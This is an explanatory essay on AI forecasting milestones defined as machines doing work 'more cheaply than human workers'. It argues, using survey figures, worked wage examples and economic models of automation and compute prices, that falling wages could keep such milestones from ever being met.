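# AI milestones defined as "cheaper than human workers" when wages respond to automation

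## Milestones that compare the cost of machines and people

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) usually forecast the date of a milestone, which is a stated condition that AI systems may never meet. Several of the best-known milestones require machines to be able to do the work that people do, and to do it for less money, or at least for no more. The cost of a person's work is mostly their wage, a market price that the spread of machines can push up or down.

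A milestone defined as "cheaper than human workers" might not be reached if wages fall in response to automation. Suppose an office pays a bookkeeper $30 an hour, and a new AI system does the same work equally well for $20. To keep her job, she offers to work for $19. That makes the AI more expensive than she is, although it can do everything it did before. The next year, the AI's cost falls to $15 and she lowers her wage to $14. If this happened in every occupation, machines could match people at everything and keep improving, yet still cost more than people.

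### The wording of the definitions

The most cited cost-based milestone comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part. One question asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", meaning that they should consider whether such machines could exist, even if nobody has bought them.

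A companion question concerned "full automation of labor". An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and labour as a whole is fully automated once that is true of every occupation. Both questions concern feasibility and use the same cost condition, but this one applies it to occupations instead of tasks.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, used a looser condition for an essay contest. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to "perform nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". This definition allows a few exceptions and requires the machine only to perform the tasks, not to do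 them better than a person. It also limits the cost of training, which the survey definitions do not mention.

Each definition has a human-cost clause, which compares the machine's cost with a person's. "More cheaply than human workers" is a strict clause, and "at human cost or less" is a weak one. They give different results only when the two costs are equal. If a machine and a person each cost $20 an hour, the machine satisfies the weak clause but not the strict one. Such a tie is a serious possibility because competition tends to pull the prices of close substitutes together. The contest definition includes the word "roughly", so a machine that cost slightly more than a person would presumably still satisfy its human-cost clause.

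It would be unfair to read the contest wording too strictly, since Schukraft and Favaloro added that AGI is notoriously hard to define, that their real interest was the potential existential threat from advanced AI, and that they would welcome essays on related ideas such as "transformative AI". Still, they invited essays on the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043, and a probability requires a clearly defined event. Two entrants who agreed about everything machines will be able to do in 2043 could give very different probabilities if they disagreed about what people will earn then.

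Like the surveys, the comparison excludes work for which customers want, or the law requires, the worker to be human, such as serving on a jury.

### Human-level at any cost, and at human cost

The human-cost clause addresses an ambiguity that Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, had already complained about. People used "human-level AI" both for a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost and for one that does so at the price of a human. Grace (2015) separated the two in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* and wrote that the first could plausibly come years before the second and should arguably be much less exciting economically. She thought people confused them mainly because they had no words to distinguish them.

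*Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, gives a fuller account using the example of a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Such a system would matter a great deal for some questions, such as how the public would react to human-level AI and whether an AI might use illicit means to get resources, but it would not replace anyone at work. For AI to displace workers, make the economy grow very fast, or speed up legitimate AI research until progress feeds on itself (an "intelligence explosion"), it has to be about as cheap as the people it replaces. On this view, the cost clause ties the milestone to its economic consequences.

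The same page also has the opposite case, in which AI replaces workers without meeting the survey's milestone. Suppose AI replaces every hairdresser by giving haircuts that are slightly worse but far cheaper. The economic change has happened and cost is no obstacle, but the milestone remains unmet because the survey wording requires machines to do the job better than people.

A milestone that machines reach once they can do the tasks well enough, whatever the cost, is a capability milestone. To see how far it lies from a cost-based one, it helps to break the machine's cost into parts. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing resources that run an AI system. The compute requirement of a task is the compute a machine needs to do one hour's worth of a person's work in it. Machine cost is then

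machine cost = compute requirement × price of compute + cost of any robot or other equipment.

Suppose the bookkeeper's pay stays at $30 an hour, and the first system able to do her job needs $400 of compute to do an hour of her work. The system reaches the capability milestone for bookkeeping but misses the human-cost clause by a factor of more than thirteen. If machine cost then halves every two years (an invented rate), it takes four halvings, or eight years, to fall below her wage. At the same rate, the ten-billion-dollar system needs eighteen halvings, or thirty-six years, to cost less than a person on $60,000 a year. Both delays occur without any fall in wages, so a system that can do every task can't necessarily do every task more cheaply than people.

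It is hard to say how long the delay would be, and AI Impacts drew no firm conclusion. It observed that few applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggested a short delay. But it also noted that some did cost more, and that an early system might be much slower than a person as well as more expensive.

With fixed wages, though, the delay is temporary. If the machine's cost keeps falling and doesn't level off above $30, the machine eventually becomes cheaper than the bookkeeper and satisfies the clause. If wages respond to automation, the clause may never be satisfied, because the bookkeeper's wage may fall along with the machine's cost.

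### Entailment and probability

Milestone A entails milestone B if B holds in every possible case in which A holds. A single coherent case in which A holds and B does not, even an unlikely one, is enough to show that A does not entail B. The $400 bookkeeping system is such a case for the two kinds of milestone discussed here.

Forecasters care about entailment because it constrains their numbers. If A entails B, then every future in which A arrives by some date is also a future in which B has arrived by that date. The futures with B include all the futures with A, and perhaps others besides. Hence

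P(B by a given date) ≥ P(A by the same date).

If A entails B, someone who gives A a 60% chance by 2043 must give B at least a 60% chance by then. A lower figure for B would be a logical mistake rather than a different opinion about technology.

A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every task well enough, so high-level machine intelligence entails the matching capability milestone and cannot be more probable than it. An entailment from capability to cost would be far more useful to forecasters, because evidence about AI is mostly about what systems can do. It would let them go from "machines will probably be able to do all this by 2043" to a probability for the milestone in the question. Without it, they must also estimate how likely the cost condition is to hold given the capability. If the capability has a 60% chance of arriving by some date and,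 given the capability, the cost condition has a 50% chance of holding by the same date, then the cost-based milestone has a 30% chance.

Often one milestone entails another only when combined with a further premise. If milestone A and premise C together entail milestone B, then B is at least as probable as A and C jointly. If A has a probability of 70% and C has a probability of 90%, their joint probability is at least 60%, and so is the probability of B. In the bookkeeping example, the further premise would be something like "machine cost has by then fallen below $30, and her wage has not moved". The capability forecast is more useful for predicting the cost-based milestone when such premises are more probable.

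### What forecasters have said

The survey dates appear to break the probability rule. The table gives Grace and colleagues' figures for the years by which the respondents' combined forecast reached a 10% and a 50% chance.

| Milestone | 10% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2022 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2164 | 2116 |

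The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they didn't give full automation of occupations the same chance until 2116, 69 years later. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can seemingly do every occupation that way too. The first milestone then entails the second, or comes very close to it, and full automation should also have at least a 50% chance by 2047.

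Averaging cannot have produced this gap. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and took the mean of the curves, so if every respondent followed the rule, the mean would too. Chance differences between the samples are also a poor explanation. The two questions drew different numbers of answers (1,714 and 774), but a gap of more than sixty years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Either many respondents do not think that automating tasks entails automating occupations, or they imagine different things when they answer the two questions.

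The researchers called the gap surprising and said they did not know its cause, but they offered several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and name one likely to be among the last automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have taken full automation to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines, contrary to the question's plain wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, also describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey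 forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the survey data, favours pooling the answers to both questions, though with only moderate confidence that this is an improvement.

Both milestones contain the same strict clause, so the clause alone cannot explain the 69-year gap. But the gap suggests that respondents may not follow definitions closely. If they answered about adoption when asked about feasibility, they could also have assumed a wage of their own, since the wording didn't specify one. Some may have compared machines with pay in 2023, others with pay in a transformed economy, and many perhaps never thought about pay at all. The 2047 figure probably combines all three kinds of answer.

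The figure is also old. The respondents answered in autumn 2023, when forecasts were changing quickly: the even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence had shifted by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. The form of the question made an even larger difference. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put them 34 years away.

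Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but as of October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon", and the 2026 review treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts. A 2019 follow-up by other researchers adds little to the series because, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they reworded many of the questions.

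*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a newer survey that put nearly the same definition to a different group. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so they are not exactly comparable with the dates in the table. Most respondents came through one newsletter and its posts on X, and as a group they expected fast progress. Even so, many people who follow AI closely now give near dates for a milestone that strictly requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. If wages can keep that requirement from ever being met, their forecasts could fail for a reason unrelated to AI's abilities.

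### Wages and the prices around them

Whether the bookkeeper really would bid her pay down to $19, and then to $14, depends on how wages are set. A wage is the price of an hour of work. Like other prices, it depends on what buyers will pay and what sellers will accept.

Employers' demand for labor depends on its marginal product, which is the value of the extra output from one more hour of work, with everything else unchanged. Suppose an extra hour of bookkeeping would bring an office $30 in errors caught and bills collected on time. The office gains by buying that hour at a wage of $25 and loses at $35. Each further hour tends to add less than the one before, because employers have the most pressing work done first. They therefore keep hiring until the marginal product falls to the wage, and in a competitive market the two end up about equal.

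A worker's marginal product can change even when her skill and effort do not. An extra hour of a bookkeeper's work may become less valuable because ten more bookkeepers have moved to town, or because software now catches the same errors. It may become more valuable if the software takes over the typing and leaves her the work that requires judgement.

The lowest wage a worker will accept depends on her opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative she gives up. If a warehouse pays $22 an hour for work a bookkeeper likes at least as much, keeping books for $19 costs her $3 an hour, and she will leave. The bidding in the opening example would then have stopped at about $22. The machine, at $20, would have kept the bookkeeping, and the human-cost clause would have held for that occupation. A machine that can do only one job can therefore usually take over that job completely, because employers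 whose work it cannot do keep wages up for the people it displaces.

Machines have opportunity costs too. The chips that run the bookkeeping system could run something else, so their owner will want as much as the best other customer would pay. Suppose an hour's worth of bookkeeping takes five units of compute at $4 each, which gives the machine cost of $20. If drug companies start bidding for the same chips and the price rises to $6 a unit, the machine cost becomes $30. The system is as capable as before, but compared with a bookkeeper paid $30 an hour, it now satisfies only the weak clause.

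An economist who studies only bookkeeping can reasonably treat the warehouse wage and the price of compute as fixed, because such a small occupation hardly affects either. General equilibrium analysis instead lets all prices, including wages and the price of compute, adjust to one another. High-level machine intelligence calls for general equilibrium analysis because its definition covers every task, including warehouse work. A machine that meets the capability part of the definition can also do the bookkeeper's fallback job, so the $22 wage she could earn there may change too.

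None of the three definitions specifies which wage to use. On the market-wage reading, the machine has to cost less than what employers pay people at the time, after wages have adjusted. On the fixed-wage reading, it has to cost less than a wage set at a stated date or amount, such as $25 an hour, and adjusted only for inflation. The phrase "feasibility, not adoption" may imply something similar, a comparison with pay before anyone deploys the machines. Some other definitions of advanced AI don't mention wages. The market-wage reading is the most literal reading of "more cheaply than human workers", but nobody can look up that wage in advance because it depends partly on the machines.

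## The argument that wages fall to meet the cost of machines

If machines can do every kind of work, a bookkeeper who loses her job to one has no other occupation to retreat to. The argument that a cost-based milestone might never arrive begins with that case:

1. Suppose that machines can do every task, and that at current wages they cost less than people in every task.
2. Employers buy work at the lowest cost, so at these wages they hire nobody.
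3. People who still want jobs offer to work for less.
4. Wages fall until, in at least one task, people cost no more than machines. Employers hire people for that task.
5. Machines are not cheaper than people in that task, so they do not do every task more cheaply, and the strict clause is false.

Steps 3 and 4 explain why people would still have jobs. A cost-minimising employer hires a person only where a machine would cost at least as much, so every employed person is a counterexample to the strict clause. As long as wages are flexible and people have jobs, the clause stays false however much machines improve.

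Because the clause uses the word "every", it would still be false if people lost 99% of today's tasks and kept the remaining 1%. The Open Philanthropy contest wording uses "nearly all", so it would presumably be satisfied in that case.

### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

- Wages are flexible, so pay can fall as far as machine cost does, and as fast.
- People will work at any positive wage.
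- Employers compete for workers, and the owners of machines compete for customers.
- A person costs her employer nothing beyond her wage.

Suppose the law sets a minimum wage of $15 an hour and machines cost $10 an hour in every task. Machines are then cheaper than anyone an employer may legally hire, and the strict clause is true. It is also true if people would rather live on their savings than work for less than $15, or if insurance, office space and supervision cost an employer $15 an hour per worker even when the wage is zero. Each of these creates a human cost floor, the lowest total cost at which an employer can hire someone, and the argument holds only until machines cost less than that.

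Competition matters because the milestone depends on what a machine costs to run, while employers respond to the price they pay for it. If one company owned every care machine, ran each for $5 an hour and charged $15, a person who worked for $14 would keep her job even though the machine cost less to run than she was paid. Competition among machine owners would push the price down towards $5, and her wage would have to fall with it.

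Step 2 also assumes that employers consider only hourly cost. Fornino and Manera (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, modelled firms for which workers and robots are perfect substitutes, and found that such firms may keep employing people even when robots produce the same output for less. This happens if a firm faces shocks it cannot insure against, if changing its stock of machines is costly, and if it can hire and fire people quickly. The firm then hires people for short periods to absorb the shocks. In that economy, a person's employment no longer proves that some machine costs as much as she does. One could reply that the expense of being stuck with an idle robot is part of the machine's cost, which would restore step 2. The problem is also smaller for software that a firm can rent by the hour and stop renting when business is slow.

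### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an economy has one kind of worker, who earns $30 an hour, and two jobs, desk work and care work. Machines can do both jobs from year 0. To match an hour of human work, they need 1 unit of compute for desk work and 10 for care work. Compute costs $50 a unit in year 0, and its price halves every year. For simplicity, the robots are free, and the hourly wage is $30 or what a machine costs to do an hour's worth of care work, whichever is lower.

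The wage follows this rule because workers can do either job, and they can charge more for care, where the competing machine is more expensive. The $30 is what an hour of care is worth to employers. For simplicity, it stays the same however many people move into care.

| Year | Desk machine, per hour | Care machine, per hour | Wage | Machine costs less in | Strict clause | Weak clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
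| 0 | $50.00 | $500.00 | $30.00 | neither job | not met | not met |
| 1 | $25.00 | $250.00 | $30.00 | desk work | not met | not met |
| 2 | $12.50 | $125.00 | $30.00 | desk work | not met | not met |
| 3 | $6.25 | $62.50 | $30.00 | desk work | not met | not met |
| 4 | $3.13 | $31.25 | $30.00 | desk work | not met | not met |
| 5 | $1.56 | $15.63 | $15.63 | desk work | not met | met |
| 6 | $0.78 | $7.81 | $7.81 | desk work | not met | met |
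| 7 | $0.39 | $3.91 | $3.91 | desk work | not met | met |

In year 1 the desk machine costs less than the workers, so they all move into care, where a machine would cost $250 an hour. Their pay stays at $30 through year 4. In year 5 the care machine costs $15.63, and the wage drops to match it because nobody will pay more for a person. After that, the wage halves every year along with the price of compute. Machines could do both jobs from the beginning, but the strict clause is false in every year of the table and would stay false in every later year.

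The workers end up in care because they have a comparative advantage there: it is the job where their disadvantage against machines is smallest. Comparative advantage guarantees very little about pay. In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant conceded that the principle applies in practically all circumstances but added that human wages can still go to zero. In the example, wages never reach zero, but by year 7 a person earns $3.91 an hour and may well decide not to work for that.

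People who find this argument persuasive sometimes describe the milestone as receding. The wage that a machine has to beat is falling, while the machines remain as capable as before and their cost keeps falling. In care work, the wage has fallen to the machine's cost by year 5, and the two remain equal as they fall together after that. In desk work, the wage is 1.2 times the machine's cost in year 1 and 9.6 times in year 4. It reaches 10 times in year 5 and stays there, because both now halve each year. Someone who tracked only these comparisons would conclude that progress stopped in year 5, but against a fixed wage of $30, machines would be cheaper in both jobs from that year on.

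The word "better" in the surveys' definition can make the cost condition harder to meet. Suppose families value an hour of the machine's care twice as highly as an hour of a person's. They will hire the person only if she charges no more than half as much. In year 5 she earns about $7.81 an hour and the machine costs $15.63, so the machine is better but more expensive and fails the weak clause too.

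### How fast wages have to fall

In the table, wages adjust instantly. If employers and workers instead renegotiate pay once a year, pay lags a year behind machine cost. In year 5 the care machine costs $15.63 and people still ask for $30. For that year, machines are cheaper than people in both jobs, and the strict clause is true. A forecast is about whether a milestone will arrive by some date, so the clause needs to be true for only a day, and a later pay cut doesn't change the result.

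The argument's weakest point, when applied to the survey question, is probably timing. The surveys ask about feasibility, so a care machine that costs $15.63 would count from the day it could exist, before anyone had bought one or threatened a worker's job with it. Wages might well still be $30 then. On that reading, falling wages would block the milestone only if they fell in anticipation of machines not yet on sale, or if the machines became cheaper so gradually that wages could keep pace at every step.

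### Why the argument survives rising wages

Pay falls by 87% in the example, but the argument holds whenever pay and the cost of the machine meet, even at a higher level. After year 4, companies might find so many profitable uses for compute that its price rises to $6 a unit, which would put the care machine at $60 an hour. Families might also have become rich enough to pay that much, with too few people to provide all the care they want, so that machines provide some of it. An employer paying $60 for a machine would rather hire a person at $30, and so would its competitors, so they would bid against one another until she earned $60. Her pay would have doubled, but the strict clause would still be false because she and the machine would cost the same.

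So a forecaster can accept the argument without expecting people to become poor. Whether full automation would raise or lower pay is a separate dispute.

### The economists' two limits on automation

Economists have known for two centuries that cheap labour can keep a working machine out of use. David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, where he wrote that machines and workers compete constantly and that machinery "can frequently not be employed until labour rises". He thought employers had less reason to use machines in America, where food was easy to come by, than in England, where expensive food pushed wages up. In his account, the price of food drives wages, and wages determine which machines are worth using. The argument about milestones adds that the cost of machines also affects wages.

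Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, uses the idea to model why some countries are so much richer than others. In the model, new technologies save labour but need more capital. Only countries with high productivity adopt them, which makes those countries more productive still. The same invention can therefore be worth using in one country but not in another, even though it works equally well in both.

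The condition for adoption is simplest in a later version by Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*. A machine for task *j* takes *k*(*j*) units of capital, each of which costs *R* per period in interest and wear, and it produces as much as one worker, who earns *w*. Firms use the machine only if

*R* × *k*(*j*) ≤ *w*.

Nakamura and Zeira rank tasks by how much capital it takes to automate them. Firms automate the cheapest tasks first and stop when the next machine would cost more than a worker. To study long-run growth, they assume that wages always stay high enough for firms to adopt every new machine. They find that this requires people to gain new tasks faster than machines take over old ones. Otherwise workers crowd into fewer tasks, each extra worker adds less output, and the wage falls below the cost of the next machine.

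That assumption is reasonable for most of economic history, but it cannot hold in the case that matters for the milestone. In Nakamura and Zeira's formula, the wage falls to zero as the share of tasks left to people falls to zero, but the cost of the next machine does not. Therefore, even if inventors produced a machine for every task, firms would not use them all.

Wages also rise in some models from the same literature. In *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira 2006), high wages give firms a reason to use machines, which in turn raise wages. Firms still compare the costs of labor and machines before automating each further task, but the two costs meet at increasingly high levels, as in the $60 version of the example.

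Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, separated two limits on automation that are easy to confuse. The technology limit, which they call *I*, marks how far up the range of tasks machines are able to go. The cost limit, *Ĩ*, marks how far firms would want them to go at current prices. Actual automation, *I*\*, stops at whichever comes first:

*I*\* = min(*I*, *Ĩ*).

Their model ranks tasks by complexity. A machine is equally productive in every task and rents for *R*. A person's productivity, *γ*(*i*), rises with the complexity of task *i*. At a wage of *W*, having people do a unit of work therefore costs *W*/*γ*(*i*), which falls as tasks become more complex. The cost limit is the task *Ĩ* at which this cost equals the machine's rent, *W*/*γ*(*Ĩ*) = *R*.

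In a hypothetical example of these limits, a machine rents for $20 an hour and makes one unit an hour in any task it can do. A person earns $30 an hour and makes 1, 1.2, 2 and 3 units an hour in four tasks, so labor costs $30, $25, $15 and $10 a unit. If machines can do only the first task, the technology limit binds, because they would also be cheaper than people in the second. If they become able to do the second, firms use them for it immediately because it saves $5 a unit. Output rises, but wages may rise or fall, since machines make production cheaper but also push people into fewer tasks.

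If machines can already do the first two tasks, the cost limit binds. If engineers then extend the machines' abilities to the third and fourth tasks, firms will still use people, because people do those tasks for $15 and $10 a unit and the machine would cost $20. Acemoglu and Restrepo proved that in this situation a further advance in automation technology does not change productivity, the wage or the rental price of machines. If the fourth task was the last one that machines could not do, the capability milestone would be reached without any change in the economic statistics.

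More capital lowers the rental price of machines relative to the wage, which raises the cost limit and brings machines into more tasks. For an economy in this position, building another data centre would matter more than giving machines a new ability.

The milestone is harder to meet in the model than in the example with desk work and care. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that capital is scarce enough for people to remain strictly cheaper than machines in the most complex task, so even machines that can do everything fail both the weak and strict clauses. In the desk-and-care example, the weak clause came true in year 5 only because the wage exactly equalled the care machine's cost. If there were enough people to do all the care, nobody would need to run a care machine, and employers would not have to pay a wage that matched its cost. The wage might be $12, and a $15.63 machine would then satisfy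 neither clause. A tie is likely where people and machines do the same task, but people may be cheaper in a task that only they do.

*Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) describes conditions in which machines take over tasks of middling complexity while people keep the simplest and the hardest. This happens when low-skilled workers earn little and machines are expensive to use in simple tasks. Minimum wages make it less likely, which fits the first premise of the argument, because people whose pay cannot fall lose work they could have kept at a lower wage.

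Some of Acemoglu and Restrepo's results point the other way. When frictions in the labour market hold wages above workers' opportunity cost, firms automate more than is efficient, so the cost limit lies further out than it would with flexible pay. In the long-run version of their model, where the stock of capital can grow, firms end up automating every task if the rental price of machines is low enough relative to the wage, an outcome they compare to the fate of horses. The argument about milestones does not exclude this outcome, because it applies only while people still have jobs. Outside that case, a wave of automation in the long-run model makes it cheaper to produce with people, which discourages further efforts to automate. Low wages could therefore delay the invention of machines as well as their use, and a forecaster who accepts this should expect the capability milestone somewhat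 later too.

### From adoption to definitions

These economists were explaining which machines firms use and what happens to pay, not defining a milestone for AI. Their work supports the claims that a machine that can do a task may stay unused because people are cheaper, and that the wage that makes people cheaper depends partly on the machines. Drawing a conclusion about high-level machine intelligence also requires assuming that its definition compares machines with the market wage. If the definition uses a fixed wage instead, both claims can be true and the milestone can still arrive on schedule.

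Economists who write about AGI tend to avoid this difficulty by leaving cost out of the definition. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI as the ability of AI systems to perform all the tasks that humans can perform, and in its model wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) likewise starts from what compute makes feasible, and derives a wage that converges to the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work. In both papers wages are a result of the model, and the arrival of AGI does not depend on them.

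Few people have applied the wage argument directly to a forecasting milestone. The closest discussions concern OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objected that work becomes less valuable once machines do it, and that people then find other work, as they did when they left farming and eventually became management consultants and software developers. On this view, what counts as AGI under the definition depends on the time and culture.

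ParrotRobot (2025), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, raised a similar problem in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*. ParrotRobot pointed out that more than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, but it would make no sense to say that farm machines now perform most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot preferred to measure AI's share of the work after the economy has adjusted. Someone replied that today's values are more informative, because a person in 1800 who asked what share of the 2025 economy is mechanised farming would hear a tiny number and wrongly conclude that mechanised farming had not mattered much.

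Their disagreement closely resembles the choice between a market wage and a fixed one, but it is about the value of work rather than workers' pay. Togelius's objection also relies on a premise about ability: he finds it preposterous that any technology would be better than people at whatever new work they invent in response to it. The wage argument does not rely on this premise, because people can keep some of the new work by charging less, even if machines are better at it.

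### What this allows a forecaster to believe

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that by 2043 machines will be able to do every task better than ordinary workers, and a 40% chance that they will be able to do every task far better than the best human experts, in both cases whatever the cost. She gives only a 20% chance of high-level machine intelligence by then, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than ordinary workers. This looks like a mistake, because she gives far surpassing the best experts, the more impressive achievement, twice the probability of high-level machine intelligence.

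Her forecasts may be consistent. Machines that far outperform every expert may still cost as much as a person in some task, so the 40% milestone does not entail the 20% one, high-level machine intelligence. That milestone does require the ability she gave 60%. If she thinks that in two-thirds of those futures people will still have jobs, at wages that have tracked the cost of machines throughout, the strict clause can come true only in the remaining third, which caps the milestone at 20%.

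She gives a 40% probability to machines outclassing experts and a 20% probability to the cost milestone. So in at least half of the futures where machines outclass experts, somebody must still be doing some task for no more than a machine would cost. She can believe that if she expects the machines to be expensive or wages to adjust. If she expects cheap machines and rigid wages, she should raise the 20%.

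## A model in which pay is tied to the price of compute

The example with desk work and care work assumed that the price of compute halved every year. After year 4, pay fell with it. In a real economy, pay and the price of compute both depend on how much compute there is and what people want it for. Restrepo derives the two together in *We Won't be Missed*, so his model can be used to test the wage argument in a world where AI can do everything and compute keeps growing.

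### Work that people or compute can do

For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*.

Here *L* is the hours people work, *Q* is the compute that machines use, and *α* is the compute requirement. If care work has an *α* of 10, then three hours of a person's time and 50 units of compute produce 3 + 50/10 = 8 hours' worth of care. If *α* is infinite, no amount of compute can replace the person.

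Total output depends on the amount of each kind of work, and doubling every amount doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Each worker has a skill that lets her do only some kinds of work. Markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn their marginal products.

Restrepo also assumes that the economy develops AGI, meaning that *α* becomes finite for every kind of work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. This definition of AGI is a capability milestone, because *α* can be enormous as long as it is finite. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and cites estimates that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

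The premise about AGI covers physical work, for which Restrepo treats *Q* as a bundle of compute and energy, and work that seems to need a human touch. He thinks enough compute can make up for the lack of that touch, and doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless system that matched the best therapists in the world. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that compute cannot replace the human touch in sport, because people watch sport for the human struggle. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his talk on the chapter, Restrepo replies that sport competes with AI-made entertainment and that even an art everyone valued infinitely would support growing wages for only a few people. He may be right about how many people could live from such work, but his reply doesn't show that machines could do it.

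### Bottleneck and supplementary work

A kind of work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra hour of it. Restrepo suggests as examples feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and the value of an extra hour of it stays below some limit. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics. People would regret having less of these, but it would not be a crisis.

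In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast discussion of the chapter, Benzell and Fradkin compare this to the difference between complements and substitutes. A complement becomes more valuable when there is more of everything else, while people can replace a close substitute with something else.

Restrepo's first result is that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people grew food, an extra hour of farming would become more and more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, because the number of people is fixed in the model. The compute needed for an hour of farming would not become more expensive in the same way, so at some point it would be worthwhile to move compute into farming.

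This is consistent with comparative advantage, which does not require both sides to specialise. When one side is far larger than the other, as compute is in Restrepo's economy, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. If machines made only bread and people made only wine, for example, the economy would have ever more bread but a fixed amount of wine, so it would do better to use some of its machines for wine.

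Supplementary work may stay entirely with people. Compute could do it, but is worth more elsewhere.

### Where pay settles

Once machines do some of every kind of work, an hour of a person's care frees ten units of compute for other uses. She is then worth exactly as much to the economy as ten more units of compute. Restrepo shows that, if all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + the compute that would replace all workers),

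where *A* is the output from one more unit of compute, and therefore its price. Compute and labour now simply add up, even if they used to multiply each other's value. Workers choose the task in which they replace the most compute, so

wage = *A* × the largest *α* among the worker's tasks.

A version of the desk-and-care example shows how an economy reaches this state. Output is worth $60 × √(hours of desk work × hours of care work). Machines have the same abilities and compute requirements as before (1 unit for desk work, 10 for care). Without machines, people divide their time equally between the two jobs and earn $30 an hour.

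| Units of compute per hour of human labour | Price of a unit | Desk machine, per hour | Care machine, per hour | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | $30.00 | 100% |
| 1 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $300.00 | $30.00 | 50% |
| 4 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $150.00 | $60.00 | 50% |
| 10 | $9.49 | $9.49 | $94.87 | $94.87 | 50% |
| 100 | $9.49 | $9.49 | $94.87 | $94.87 | 9% |
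| 1,000 | $9.49 | $9.49 | $94.87 | $94.87 | 1% |

By the second row, machines do all the desk work and all the human workers have moved into care. As compute grows, desk work becomes plentiful and care scarce, so pay rises and the price of compute falls. At 10 units of compute, the care machine costs as much as a person. After that, owners divide new compute between the two jobs, so neither becomes scarcer relative to the other, and pay and the price of compute stop changing.

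In the earlier version, pay fell towards zero because the price of compute did. Here the price of compute never falls below $9.49, because one more unit always adds at least that much to output. Pay therefore has a minimum too, even though the amount of compute grows without end.

Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because output grows at the same rate as compute while pay stays constant. As a rough illustration of the scale, Restrepo assumes that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. Eight billion brains would then perform at most 8 × 10²⁷, which is negligible compared with 10⁵⁴.

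He also lets compute do scientific research, assuming that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Output then grows faster than compute, but at a steady rate rather than explosively. For example, if compute grows by 30% a year, his formulas can give 10% annual growth in technology and 40% in output. Pay still equals the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, so in this example it rises by 10% a year, as better technology makes each unit of compute worth more. Labour's share still shrinks.

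### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than they were before AGI. The proof uses a hypothetical case in which a representative 1% of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces things the way people did before it. With constant returns, they produce 1% of what the whole workforce used to produce, all of which went to wages. The rest of the economy loses their contribution, which in a competitive market equals 1% of total wages after AGI. Competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise total output, so the loss must be at least as large as the gain. Total wages after AGI must therefore be at least as high as before. In the table, when there are 4 units of compute per hour of labour, workers who moved to the zone would produce $30 an hour there, and the rest of the economy would lose $60 an hour.

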